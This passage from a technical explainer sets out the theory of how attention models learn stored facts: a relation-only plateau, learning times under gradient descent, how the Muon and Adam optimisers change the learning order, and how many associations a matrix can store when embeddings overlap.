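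The same calculation would require 8R√(2D)L noise tokens, twice the stated number. The stated condition is still sufficient because two of the estimates are looser than necessary. The distance between two probability distributions is at most √2, not 2, and for very small α the last stage takes a negligible share of the time.

The proof requires extraordinarily small starting weights. It shrinks α to make the first stage very long, which leaves enough time for the last stage. For a table with 4 relations and 8 equally common answers to each, the constants in the proof require the logarithm of α to be around −10¹⁹. In Nichani and colleagues' experiment with a table of this size, it was −11.5.

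### The experiment

Nichani and colleagues trained the linear attention model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation, and plotted the loss over about 8,000 steps of gradient descent. The loss began at log 32, fell to a plateau at log 8, and later fell to zero. On the plateau, the model gave roughly equal probability to the eight possible answers for the relation. The researchers call this the "hallucination" stage because the answers are plausible but mostly wrong.

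They also plotted two partial losses. The relation-only loss counts a prediction as correct if it fits the relation, so for "capital of France" it is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all capitals. The subject-only loss does the same with all answers that are true of the subject. If the predictions are exactly uniform over the remaining candidates at each stage, the three losses have these values:

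| Stage | Total loss | Relation-only loss | Subject-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | log 32 ≈ 3.47 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| Plateau | log 8 ≈ 2.08 | 0 | log 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first drop in the total loss comes entirely from learning the relation. At the start, the four answers that are true of the subject have a combined probability of 4/32, or 1/8. On the plateau, their combined probability is still 1/8, all of it on the one answer that also fits the relation. The model has therefore learned nothing about which answers belong to the subject.

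The growth-rate formula predicts that the model learns the relation first. If each relation's eight answers are equally common, the squared distance from a relation's answer distribution to the uniform one is 1/8 − 1/32, so the distance is about 0.306. Each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts, which gives a growth rate of about 0.077. For a subject, the squared distance is 1/4 − 1/32, so the distance is about 0.468, but each subject appears in only a sixteenth of the prompts, which gives a growth rate of about 0.029. The relation's growth rate is therefore about 2.6 times the subject's.

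Nichani and colleagues started all the weights in this run at 0.00001. At a rate of 0.077, a relation's attention weight would reach 1 at about time 160, if the approximation held that long. By then, a subject's attention weight would be about 0.0005, and its votes would be less than a millionth. The loss curve looks flat on the plateau because votes this small have no visible effect on the predictions, even though the weights behind them are growing exponentially.

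Learning the relations does not change the subjects' growth rate either, at least when answers are evenly spread. Prompts that contain "France" are divided equally among the four relations, and on the plateau the model gives a probability of 1/8 to each of the eight answers for the relation in the prompt. Averaged over the four relations, each of the 32 answers gets 1/32, the same as at the start, so the error signal for "France" is unchanged.

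The run falls well outside the theorem's conditions. With 4 relations and 8 answers to each, the theorem requires at least 128 subjects, and the run had 16. The theorem also requires 64 noise tokens for every token of prompt length. Nichani and colleagues do not give the number of noise tokens for this run. Their storage capacity experiments used prompts of 32 tokens and as many noise tokens as subjects and relations combined. With the same setup, this run would have had 20 noise tokens, and the theorem would require 2,048.

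The starting weights also differ from those in the theorem. When all weights start equal, W_KQ(z)² − Σ_a W_OV(a, z)² is −31 × 10⁻¹⁰, and because this is negative, the argument that attention stays above α no longer works as written. The stronger lower bound still applies. Each token's value weights start equal, so no attention weight can fall below 0.00001, and the convergence proof holds with 0.00001 in place of α.

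The relation-only stage thus appears under much milder conditions than the theorem requires. The theorem's conditions are stricter because its proof uses the fastest growth a subject could have, which is 2/16 = 0.125 here, while the estimated rate is 0.029. The worst-case assumption is even less accurate for noise tokens, whose error signal is zero at the start if all answers are equally common. Li and colleagues prove that when every fact has its own answer, noise tokens never affect the predictions if training starts from a suitably symmetric state.

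### Softmax attention and overlapping embeddings

Nichani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single softmax attention head and fixed random embeddings. They saw the same three stages over about 4,000 steps. The relation-only loss dropped to zero while the subject-only loss was still well above zero, and the model learned the subjects afterwards.

This run restores two features that the theory leaves out, so it is evidence that the order of learning does not depend on leaving out softmax or on using one-hot embeddings. However, the proof does not extend to this run. The conserved quantity exists because linear attention allows a token's attention weight to increase while its value weights decrease, or the reverse, without changing the predictions. Softmax attention does not allow this.

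*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) identifies the quantities that gradient flow conserves in a layer of softmax attention with separate query, key, value and output matrices. One basic quantity compares the query and key matrices, and the other compares the value and output matrices. Apart from certain degenerate cases, every other conserved quantity in a single head is a function of these two. None of them ties the attention weights to the value weights, so the argument that a token's attention and votes must grow together has no direct counterpart here.

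Part of the reasoning probably carries over, because each relation appears more often than each subject whatever kind of attention the model uses. The relation's value weights therefore receive a corrective signal more often. But a single run isn't enough to separate this cause from others, such as interference between the random embeddings.

### What the theorem leaves open

According to the growth-rate formula, a rare relation can be learned after the subjects if facts are not equally common. In the run above, a relation that appeared in only 2 per cent of prompts would have a growth rate of about 0.006, well below that of the subjects. The model would then learn which answers belong to a country before it learned which of those answers is correct for this relation. Nichani and colleagues note that the intermediate stage may look different if subjects do not far outnumber relations.

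The written proof has a gap when some answers are more common than others, which can happen even with equally common facts, as when many countries share the euro. The proof bounds the weights of subject and noise tokens, then treats the votes of every token except the relation as small. But the end token, which is in every prompt, is neither a subject nor a noise token, so the proof does not bound its weights. If all answers are equally common, its error signal starts at zero and the problem does not arise. Otherwise, it learns the overall frequency of each answer, and it can do so quickly. For example, if the answers in the 16-subject run were drawn at random, its growth rate would typically be about 0.12, higher than that of the relations. The model could still reach a relation-only prediction, because the relation's votes can make up for those of the end token, but the proof would need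 an extra step to show this.

The largest open question is how long the relation-only stage lasts. The sequential-learning theorem guarantees one moment at which the model predicts from the relation alone, and the convergence theorem guarantees that it eventually gets every answer right. Neither theorem gives the time between the two. The growth rates suggest that in the 16-subject run the subjects need about 2.6 times as long as the relations to grow away from zero, but these rates describe only the early, exponential part of learning. As a token's votes become large and the predictions improve, its error signal shrinks and its growth slows. A full account of the learning times must also follow the weights through this later phase. Li and colleagues do this under stronger assumptions about the table of facts and the starting weights.

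## How long each part takes to learn

Li and colleagues calculated how long linear attention takes to learn the relations and the subjects, and therefore how long the stage between them lasts. They found that the subjects take roughly √(S/R) times as long to learn as the relations. This result relies on stricter assumptions than the proofs by Nichani and colleagues: all facts are equally common, every subject–relation pair has its own answer, and training starts from weights that treat all subjects alike and all relations alike.

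### From 82,000 weights to four

With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the table has 1,024 answers. Each of the 80 subject and relation tokens has one attention weight and 1,024 value weights, which makes 82,000 numbers. But two subjects that start with equivalent weights and appear equally often also receive equivalent updates, so they stay equivalent throughout training. The same is true of any two relations. Four numbers are then enough to determine every prediction:

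- u_S is the attention weight that all subjects share.
- v_S is the value strength of the subjects. Each subject's value weights for its R true answers are v_S/√R higher than its value weights for all other answers.
- u_R is the attention weight that all relations share.
- v_R is the value strength of the relations. Each relation's value weights for its S answers are v_R/√S higher than for the rest.

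Because of the square roots, v_S and v_R are the lengths of these patterns of value weights for any number of answers. A subject therefore adds an extra b_S = u_S v_S/√R to the score of each of its true answers, and a relation adds an extra b_R = u_R v_R/√S to the score of each of its answers. Noise tokens add equally to every answer's score, so they do not affect the prediction.

### The prediction as a product

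Take the question "capital of France". Paris gets both votes, so it contributes e^(b_S + b_R) to the denominator of the final softmax. The other R − 1 answers about France contribute e^(b_S) each, the other S − 1 capitals contribute e^(b_R) each, and the remaining (S − 1)(R − 1) answers contribute 1 each. The sum of all these terms is

(e^(b_S) + S − 1) · (e^(b_R) + R − 1).

The probability of the right answer is therefore P_S · P_R, with

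P_S = e^(b_S) / (e^(b_S) + S − 1) and P_R = e^(b_R) / (e^(b_R) + R − 1).

P_S is the total probability of all answers that are true of the subject, and P_R is the total probability of all answers that fit the relation. In the example, with no votes, every answer has a probability of 1/1,024, so P_S is 1/64 and P_R is 1/16. In a perfect relation-only stage, P_R would be 1 and P_S would still be 1/64.

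P_S reaches one half when b_S reaches log(S − 1), which is about 4.14 for 64 subjects. The relation vote needs to reach only log 15, about 2.71, because it has fewer alternatives to outweigh.

Li and colleagues define the learning time of each part as the time at which it reaches 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen error. T_S is the learning time for the subject part, and T_R is the learning time for the relation part. Once both parts have reached 1 − δ, the probability of the right answer is at least 1 − 2δ.

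### Two separate pairs of equations

Under gradient flow, the four numbers follow these equations:

dv_S/dt = u_S · (1 − P_S) / ((S − 1)√R)

du_S/dt = v_S · (1 − P_S) / (S√R)

dv_R/dt = u_R · (1 − P_R) / ((R − 1)√S)

du_R/dt = v_R · (1 − P_R) / (R√S)

The subject and relation equations don't contain each other's quantities. This is because the loss on each example, −log(P_S · P_R), equals −log P_S − log P_R, and each term depends on only one pair of numbers.

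The previous section showed that, on the plateau, learning the relations doesn't change the subjects' growth rate, because its effects average out over all prompts with the same subject. Here, this is true throughout training. The error signal from "France" to Paris is (1 − P_S)/1,024, regardless of P_R.

The model learns the relations and the subjects independently, but it learns the relations faster, which produces the relation-only stage. If it had already learned the relations perfectly when training began, it would still need just as long to learn the subjects.

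### Exponential growth, then saturation

The conservation law from the previous section carries over: v_S²/S − u_S²/(S − 1) stays constant. If u_S and v_S start out nearly equal, this constant is close to zero, and the two subject equations combine into one equation for the vote:

db_S/dt = (2/τ_S) · b_S · (1 − P_S), with τ_S = √(RS(S − 1)).

For the relation vote, τ_R = √(SR(R − 1)) replaces τ_S. In the example, τ_S is about 254 and τ_R is about 124.

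While the votes are small, 1 − P_S is close to 1 and b_S grows exponentially, doubling about every 90 units of time. The relation vote doubles about every 45. Shrinking the initial weights by some factor therefore adds a delay proportional to the logarithm of that factor.

Growth slows once P_S approaches 1, because the remaining error, 1 − P_S, multiplies every update. This is softmax saturation, and it comes from the final softmax. If δ now stands for the current error 1 − P_S, the equation for the vote becomes

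d(1/δ)/dt = (2/τ_S) · b_S · (1 − δ).

In this phase b_S is about log(S/δ), which changes slowly, so 1/δ grows almost in proportion to time. Reaching a small error δ takes time of order 1/δ, divided by a logarithm.

Simpler models slow down in much the same way. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, its loss falls as 1/t while its weights grow only as log t. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this to networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, once training has fitted all examples. That power is two for linear attention, which has two weight matrices, so their general rate for the loss becomes 1/(t log t). This agrees with the result for factual recall. The extra logarithm appears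 because attention keeps growing along with the value weights and amplifies each change in them.

The slowdown depends on the step size as well as on the loss. When Lyu and Li trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, they increased the step size as the loss fell, which gradient flow does not do. The loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 passes through the data.

### The learning times

Li and colleagues combine the two phases in a theorem. Let u₀ and v₀ be the starting attention weight and value strength, the same for subjects and relations, and both below 1. For δ of at most one half, the learning times are, up to constant factors,

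T_S ≈ √(RS(S − 1)) · [ log(√R · log(S − 1) / (u₀ + v₀)) + (1/δ − 1) / log((1/δ − 1)(S − 1)) ]

T_R ≈ √(SR(R − 1)) · [ log(√S · log(R − 1) / (u₀ + v₀)) + (1/δ − 1) / log((1/δ − 1)(R − 1)) ]

The first term in each bracket is the time for exponential growth, and the second is the time spent in saturation. The growth term usually dominates for moderate accuracy, and the saturation term dominates for very high accuracy. In both cases the ratio of T_S to T_R is about √((S − 1)/(R − 1)), apart from logarithmic factors. This is close to √(S/R) when S and R are large.

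Quadrupling the number of subjects makes the subject part take about four times as long to learn. It also roughly doubles the time for the relation part, even though each relation appears as often as before, because each relation's signal is spread over four times as many answers.

With exact gradients, these times do not depend on the length of the prompt or the number of noise tokens.

For 64 subjects and 16 relations, integrating the vote equations from starting weights of 0.1 gives these times:

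| Error δ of each part | Relation part | Subject part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 535 | 996 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 693 | 1,233 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 1,578 | 2,715 | 1.72 |
| 0.001 | 7,913 | 13,876 | 1.75 |

At time 693, the model puts 90 per cent of its probability on answers that fit the relation. The subject part has risen only from 1.6 to 2.6 per cent, so the right answer has a probability of about 2.4 per cent. By time 1,233, the relation part is above 98 per cent and the right answer has a probability of about 89 per cent. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 then takes far longer than all the training before it.

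If the starting weights were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the relation part would take about 300 units longer to reach 90 per cent, and the subject part about 600 units longer. The interval between them would grow from 540 to about 830 units, but the ratio of the two times would barely change. The ratio therefore measures the relative speed of the two parts well, but it does not give the length of the relation-only stage in training steps.

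### Why the ratio is not S/R

In the example, the model learns relations faster than subjects, but less than four times as fast, even though each relation appears in four times as many prompts as each subject. This is because a subject narrows the 1,024 answers to 16, while a relation narrows them only to 64, which makes up for part of the difference in frequency.

The growth-rate formula from the earlier proof gives the same result. It multiplies a token's frequency by the distance between its answer distribution and the uniform one:

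- For a subject, the frequency is 1/64 and the distance is about 0.248, so the rate is about 1/258.
- For a relation, the frequency is 1/16 and the distance is about 0.121, so the rate is about 1/132.

When S and R are large, these rates approach 1/(S√R) and 1/(R√S), which would be 1/256 and 1/128 here. The relation weights therefore initially grow about twice as fast as the subject weights.

The square root comes from the interaction between attention and value weights. Each fact makes up 1/1,024 of the training data, so the initial error signals from "France" to Paris and from "capital" to Paris are nearly equal. At equal attention, the value weights for subjects and relations would therefore grow at nearly the same speed. But the attention weight adds up the signals from all of a token's answers. A relation has 64 answers and a subject has 16, so at equal value weights the relation's attention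 grows four times as fast. When two quantities drive each other's growth, their joint growth rate is the geometric mean of the two separate rates. The relation's advantage is therefore the geometric mean of 1 and 4, which is 2.

If all attention weights were frozen at the same value and only the value weights were trained, the subject part would take only about 1.2 times as long as the relation part to reach 90 per cent. Most of the gap between their learning times in this example therefore depends on attention being trainable.

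The ratio also depends on the assumption that every fact has its own answer. If each of the 16 relations had only eight equally common answers, shared among the 64 subjects, knowing the relation would narrow the choice much further. The growth-rate formula would then give a ratio of about 5.9 instead of 1.95. For relations such as "currency" or "continent", √(S/R) probably understates the gap.

### Simulations and training runs

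In Li and colleagues' simulation with 64 subjects (S) and 16 relations (R), the subject part took about twice as long to learn as the relation part. They also solved the equations numerically for values of S and R from 4 to 1,024, with a target of 90 per cent for each part. The ratio of the subject part's learning time to the relation part's grew roughly in proportion to √S and fell with R as 1/√R predicts.

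These simulations included cases with more relations than subjects, where the order reverses and the model learns the subjects first. The order depends on which set is larger, because nothing in the task marks a token as a subject or a relation, and swapping S and R in the equations swaps the two learning times.

The logarithmic factors can still be sizeable. For 1,024 subjects and 4 relations, √((S − 1)/(R − 1)) is about 18, but integrating the equations from starting weights of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 10 at 90 per cent. Both are far below S/R, which is 256.

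The simulations solve the same equations as the theorem, so they test its approximations but not its assumptions. Li and colleagues also trained the linear attention model itself with stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps, using batches of 128 examples and no symmetric start, and averaged the results over three random starts. They measured time as the sum of the step sizes so far, which corresponds to time under gradient flow even when the step size changes during training. In these runs, the ratio scaled with S and R as predicted, and the learning times showed the same shift into saturation.

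### What the symmetric start and exact gradients leave out

If v_S starts positive, every subject already slightly favours its true answers. The relations do the same, so the model ranks every right answer first before training begins, though by a tiny margin. If v₀ is zero and u₀ is positive, the value weights contain no facts at first, as in the proofs by Nichani and colleagues, but the equations still produce the same growth after a short delay. Li and colleagues note that the result also extends to other small starting values, including negative ones, with minor changes to the u₀ + v₀ term. The exception is when attention and value strength start with opposite signs and almost equal sizes. Both then shrink towards zero, and learning can take arbitrarily long.

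With random starting weights, each subject starts from different values. In the example, a subject whose weights start three times closer to zero would take about 280 units of time longer to learn. The model would then learn the subjects one after another, and a single learning time would describe only their average.

Exact gradients also rule out accidental links between noise tokens and answers. When a model trains on batches of fresh examples, such links tend to cancel out, but a model that sees the same small training set repeatedly can memorise them.

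Equal frequencies are probably the least realistic assumption. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) instead assumes a hierarchy of fact frequencies and supports it with evidence from language data. According to the growth-rate formula, a subject that appears a tenth as often, with the same mix of questions, is learned at a tenth of the speed. If some questions about a subject are more common than others, progress on the relations no longer cancels out of the subject's error signals, and the two pairs of equations become linked. The model could then reach high accuracy on common subjects while still answering questions about rare ones from the relation alone.

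## How the choice of optimiser changes the order

The √(S/R) gap between the learning times is specific to plain gradient descent. Developers usually train large language models with Adam, though some, including those of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, now use Muon, an optimiser from 2024. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis for idealised versions of both. They found that with Muon, the model learns subjects and relations in almost the same time. With Adam, the order depends on which vectors represent the tokens, and for some choices the model learns the subjects first.

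### Muon and Adam as flows

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of outer products of unit vectors, each scaled by a singular value, with the vectors on each side mutually orthogonal. Muon averages recent gradients, splits the result into these terms and sets every nonzero singular value to one, so a direction with a weak gradient moves as far as a direction with a strong one. In practice it approximates this with a few matrix multiplications. As the step size goes to zero, the averaging stops mattering and Muon becomes spectral gradient flow, in which each weight matrix changes at a rate equal to its negative gradient with every nonzero singular value set to one.

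Adam divides a running average of each matrix entry's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient hardly changes between steps, the result is close to 1 or −1. The limit is sign gradient flow, in which every entry with a nonzero gradient moves at the same speed and the gradient determines only whether the entry increases or decreases.

### How spectral flow removes the relations' advantage

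In the earlier example of 64 subjects and 16 relations, suppose they all start with the same small attention weight u₀. The gradient of the value weights then initially has 63 singular values of about u₀/256 for directions that distinguish subjects, and 15 of about u₀/128 for directions that distinguish relations. Under gradient flow, the relations' value strength v_R therefore grows twice as fast as the subjects' value strength v_S. Spectral flow sets all 78 singular values to 1, so v_S and v_R both grow at speed 1.

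The attention weights behave differently. Because the last token is always the end token, their gradient has a single nonzero singular value. Setting it to one fixes the overall size of the update but not how the update divides between subjects and relations. If v_S and v_R start equal, the attention weights follow

du_S/dt = (1/√S) · (1 − P_S)/N

du_R/dt = (1/√R) · (1 − P_R)/N

where N = √((1 − P_S)² + (1 − P_R)²), and P_S and P_R are the subject and relation parts of the prediction, as before.

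Each relation's attention weight still grows about √(S/R) times as fast as each subject's, or twice as fast in the example. But the relation vote, u_R v_R/√S, is divided by a larger number than the subject vote, u_S v_S/√R, which cancels the difference in growth. If the weights start very small, both votes grow at first as roughly t²/√(2SR), or t²/45 in the example.

The subject part then reaches one half after a time of order (SR)^(1/4) · √log(S − 1). Li and colleagues prove the general result for S ≥ R ≥ 4 and small, equal starting weights. Up to constant factors,

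T_S ≈ (SR)^(1/4) · √log[(1/δ − 1)(S − 1)].

For moderate accuracy, the relation part takes

T_R ≈ (SR)^(1/4) · log[(1/δ − 1)(R − 1)] / √log(R − 1),

and for high accuracy it takes as long as the subject part. The ratio of the two times stays near one, apart from logarithmic factors. Relations keep a small lead at first because their votes have fewer alternatives to outweigh.

Integrating the equations for 64 subjects and 16 relations, again from starting weights of 0.1, gives these times:

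| Error δ of each part | Relation part | Subject part | Ratio under spectral flow | Ratio under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 12.6 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 15.7 | 1.02 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 0.99 | 1.72 |
| 0.001 | 21.3 | 21.1 | 0.99 | 1.75 |

When the relation part reaches 90 per cent, the subject part is already at about 88 per cent. Under gradient flow it was at 2.6 per cent at the same point, so the relation-only stage has practically disappeared. The times cannot be compared with those for gradient flow, because one unit of time corresponds to a different amount of movement in each.

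Spectral flow also avoids most of the slowdown at high accuracy. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 14 per cent to the training time, whereas under gradient flow it multiplies the time by five. Under spectral flow, the updates don't shrink as the error falls. The value strengths keep growing at speed 1, and the attention update keeps its full size and goes mostly to whichever part has the larger error. The votes therefore keep growing roughly as t², and the learning times depend only on the logarithm of 1/δ.

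This analysis relies more on the symmetric start than the gradient flow analysis does. If v_S and v_R start at different values, they no longer cancel in the attention equations, and Li and colleagues leave that case open. The difference should matter less as training goes on, because v_S and v_R grow by the same amount and so their ratio approaches one.

### Why Adam depends on the embeddings

If we rotate all token embeddings in the same way and rotate both weight matrices to match, every score stays the same and the gradients rotate too. Training under gradient flow then follows the same path, rotated. The same is true of spectral flow, because rotating a matrix changes its singular vectors but not its singular values. Results for one-hot embeddings therefore hold for any other set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors.

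Unlike spectral flow, sign flow depends on which vectors represent the tokens. Suppose the update is 0.9 for a common association and 0.1 for a rare one. With one-hot vectors, the update matrix has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1). Taking signs gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both associations grow equally. If the tokens are represented by (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same update has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), and taking signs turns every entry into 1. This is a step of 2 for the common association and 0 for the rare one. Spectral flow takes a step of 1 for each association in both cases.

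Li and colleagues worked out the sign-flow learning times for one-hot vectors and for Hadamard vectors, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. Subjects, relations and answers can each have either kind, which makes eight combinations. Three of them show how far the results can differ, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Subject, relation and answer vectors | Subject part | Relation part | Ratio | Ratio for S = 64, R = 16 |
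|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, one-hot, one-hot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hadamard, one-hot, Hadamard | (SR)^(1/4) | (S/R)^(1/4) | √R | 4 |
| One-hot, Hadamard, Hadamard | (R/S)^(1/4) | (SR)^(1/4) | 1/√S | 1/8 |

In the last row, the model learns the subjects first even though there are four times as many subjects as relations. The attention weights are part of the reason. Attention to every subject has to grow, so the update points along the sum of the subject vectors. Four one-hot vectors, for example, sum to (1, 1, 1, 1), and sign flow moves all four entries at full speed. Four Hadamard vectors sum to (2, 0, 0, 0), so only one entry moves and each token's attention grows half as fast. With 16 relations, Hadamard vectors slow the growth of their attention by a factor of four. The value weights also favour the subjects, and in the last row the subject vote grows as 2t² while the relation vote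 grows as t²/32.

Five of the eight combinations give a ratio near one, two put the subjects first, and one puts the relations first. A real model's embeddings are neither one-hot nor Hadamard, and they change during training. The theory therefore gives no general prediction for the order under Adam.

### Training runs with all three optimisers

Li and colleagues also trained the single attention layer with Muon and Adam for 50,000 steps, again from three random starts. These runs include the momentum, noise and finite steps that the flows leave out. The ratio of the learning times again agreed with the theory, and the times grew only with the logarithm of 1/δ, unlike with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

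The researchers then used a more realistic task, training a small Pythia language model with 35 million parameters on 49,152 facts about 8,192 invented people. Each person had six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and workplace. For each attribute, they trained the model on four question templates and tested it on two others. They tracked how often an answer belonged to the wrong person and how often to the wrong attribute.

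Under all three optimisers, mistakes about the person (subject error) were far more common than mistakes about the attribute. With SGD, subject error barely fell before step 10,000. It fell much earlier with Muon, and at a point between the two with AdamW, a common version of Adam. After step 30,000 all three had similar accuracy, so in this experiment Muon saved training time but did not produce a more accurate model.

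Muon shortened the relation-only stage here but did not remove it. That fits the theory, because with so many subjects and so few relations even the logarithmic factors matter. For 8,192 subjects and six relations, √(log(S − 1)/log(R − 1)) is about 2.4, while the corresponding factor for gradient flow, √((S − 1)/(R − 1)), is about 40. These figures are only a rough guide to a multi-layer softmax transformer. The size of SGD's delay is also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues kept the step sizes from the single-layer runs and report no separate tuning for Pythia.

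### Facts that seldom appear in training

Muon should also speed up the learning of subjects that real text seldom mentions, because it gives weak directions the same step size as strong ones. This benefit does not show when all subjects appear equally often.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* proves that, for a single memory matrix with orthogonal embeddings, gradient descent learns rare facts more slowly than common ones. The loss on a fact with frequency p falls as 1/(pt), where t is training time. Under Muon, the loss on every fact falls exponentially at nearly the same rate. If some training answers are wrong at random and frequencies follow a power law with exponent β, the excess loss after T steps is at most of order 1/T² with Muon, ignoring logarithmic factors, and at least of order 1/T^(1−1/β) with gradient descent. For β = 2, training ten times as long reduces Muon's upper bound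 a hundredfold and gradient descent's lower bound about threefold.

In the same paper's simulations, rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length made gradient descent faster, but it still learned rare facts later than Muon did. The researchers also trained language models of about 100 million parameters, choosing the best of seven step sizes for each amount of data. Loss fell more steeply with data under Muon than under SGD, but they did not include Adam in that comparison.

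In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model with each optimiser on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Both optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often, but Muon learned the rare ones faster and more evenly.

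They also tested which weights benefit from Muon by training models on web text with Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.924 with Adam throughout and 3.565 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights, gave 3.893. Using it only for the value and output matrices gave 3.764, and using it for the MLPs as well lowered the loss to 3.586, about 94 per cent of the full improvement. This agrees with the analysis of linear attention, where spectral flow balances subjects and relations mainly by changing the updates to the value weights.

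With overlapping embeddings, Muon's advantage depends on the batch size and the stage of training. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many facts a d × d matrix returns correctly after one step when the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to i^(−β). With a large enough batch, Muon recovers about d^(1+1/(2β)) facts and SGD about d^(1/(2β)). For d = 1,000 and β = 1.5, that is about 10,000 facts for Muon and 10 for SGD, ignoring constants and logarithms.

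With a small batch of B examples, however, both SGD and Muon recover only about B^(1/β) facts, because neither can learn facts that are not in the batch. SGD stops gaining from larger batches at around √d examples, or about 32 here, whereas Muon continues to gain up to around d^(β+1/2), or about a million. Over many steps, in a simplified model of training, SGD catches up with Muon's rate of progress and both approach the same limit. The Pythia runs show a similar pattern, in which Muon has a large early lead but there is little difference at the end.

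### Whether the learning order is useful

Removing the relation-only stage may have a drawback. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that learning one thing at a time can help a model find structure that different tasks share. They tested this with a linear network that had seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain used its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into a particular vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output domain pairs.

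With SGD, the network also gave the right outputs for the 35 pairs it had never seen. Its shared layer had come close to rank 4, just enough to represent the four numbers. When trained using Muon's update rule without momentum, the network fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the unseen pairs. Its shared layer had a much higher rank, a sign that it had memorised the training pairs separately. Dragutinović and colleagues saw a similar failure in a two-layer softmax transformer trained with Muon.

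The slower order is not always better, even in their own experiments. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned to use it first, and Muon did better.

Li and colleagues reply that the two sets of results are compatible, because factual recall tests the model on the same facts it saw in training. Their model was unlikely to show a benefit from the order, because under gradient flow it learns the two parts independently, and the table of facts is arbitrary. Real facts have more structure (someone who works in Lyon probably speaks French), and a model that memorises each fact separately could miss that structure.

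Muon may also make models memorise things they would do better to ignore. *Optimizer-Model Consistency (2026)* describes an experiment with text so corrupted that a model could learn it only by rote. Models trained with Muon began to memorise this text much earlier than those trained with the two other optimisers.

Whether an optimiser loses the learning order may depend on noise. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that small batches, which make gradients noisier, can restore the order under Muon. Without noise, Muon discards the size of the gradients, so 0.1 and 0.2 both become 1. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 before taking the sign, the average results are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the stronger direction again moves twice as fast, as it would under gradient descent. In their experiments, smaller batches led both vision and language models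 to simpler internal representations, with lower effective rank.

How small the batches must be depends on the task. Li and colleagues used 128 examples per batch for the single attention layer, and Muon still learned subjects and relations at the balanced rates that the noise-free theory predicts. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained their network on batches, but the noise was not enough for it to learn the shared structure. In the theory of Jacobs and Burkholz, the restored order is weak for two-layer linear networks and becomes more pronounced with depth, so it may be hard to detect in a single attention layer.

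## How many facts fit when embeddings overlap

The proofs about learning order and learning times use mutually orthogonal embeddings, which limit how many associations a matrix can store. With one-hot vectors, d equals the number of tokens, so a d × d matrix has d² entries but stores only d associations, one for each input. Language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so their embeddings have to overlap. The overlap causes interference between associations, but it lets a matrix store many more of them than it has rows.

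### From d associations to nearly d²

Nichani and colleagues proved that with random embeddings of length one, a d × d matrix can store about d² associations, apart from logarithmic factors. They used the plain sum of outer products and assumed that every input has its own answer.

Suppose the memory holds P pairs of countries and capitals. We can test it on France by subtracting Rome's score from Paris's score. The France–Paris pair contributes 1 to this difference on average, which is the signal. The Japan–Tokyo pair contributes the overlap between France and Japan, multiplied by the difference between Tokyo's overlap with Paris and its overlap with Rome. Each overlap is of order 1/√d, so the product is of order 1/d. Because such contributions are as likely to be negative as positive, P of them add up to noise of order √P/d, which stays below the signal as long as P is well below d².

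The full calculation gives the difference a mean of 1 and a variance of

2/d + 1/d² + 2(P − 2)/d².

With 100 dimensions and 200 pairs, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so a wrong answer outranks the right one only if the noise is more than four standard deviations from its mean. With 2,000 pairs, the standard deviation is about 0.65. If the noise is roughly normal, about 6 per cent of the wrong answers outrank the right one.

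The logarithms appear because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong answer, for every input. That makes P(P − 1) comparisons, and the memory fails if any of them goes wrong. Nichani and colleagues used a general bound on rare deviations, which requires d² to be at least a constant times P(log P)⁴.

The plain sum does much worse when many inputs share an answer. Suppose 20 countries use the same currency and we ask about Japan. The shared currency's score then includes Japan's overlap with each of those countries, which is of order 1/√d rather than 1/d. With 100 dimensions, the noise from these 20 countries alone is about √(20/100), or 0.45. In the worst case, the capacity falls to about d.

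### The exact limit for one matrix

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact limit when every input has its own answer and the embeddings are random Gaussian vectors. For large d, a matrix that returns all P answers correctly exists if P log P is below d²/2, but not if it is above. With the natural logarithm, the limit for d = 100 is about 755 associations. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) independently derives the same threshold using methods from statistical physics.

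If we rescale the scores so that the wrong ones have a standard deviation of 1, the largest of P wrong scores is about √(2 log P), and the right score in a plain sum averages d/√P. Setting the two equal gives the threshold, d² = 2P log P.

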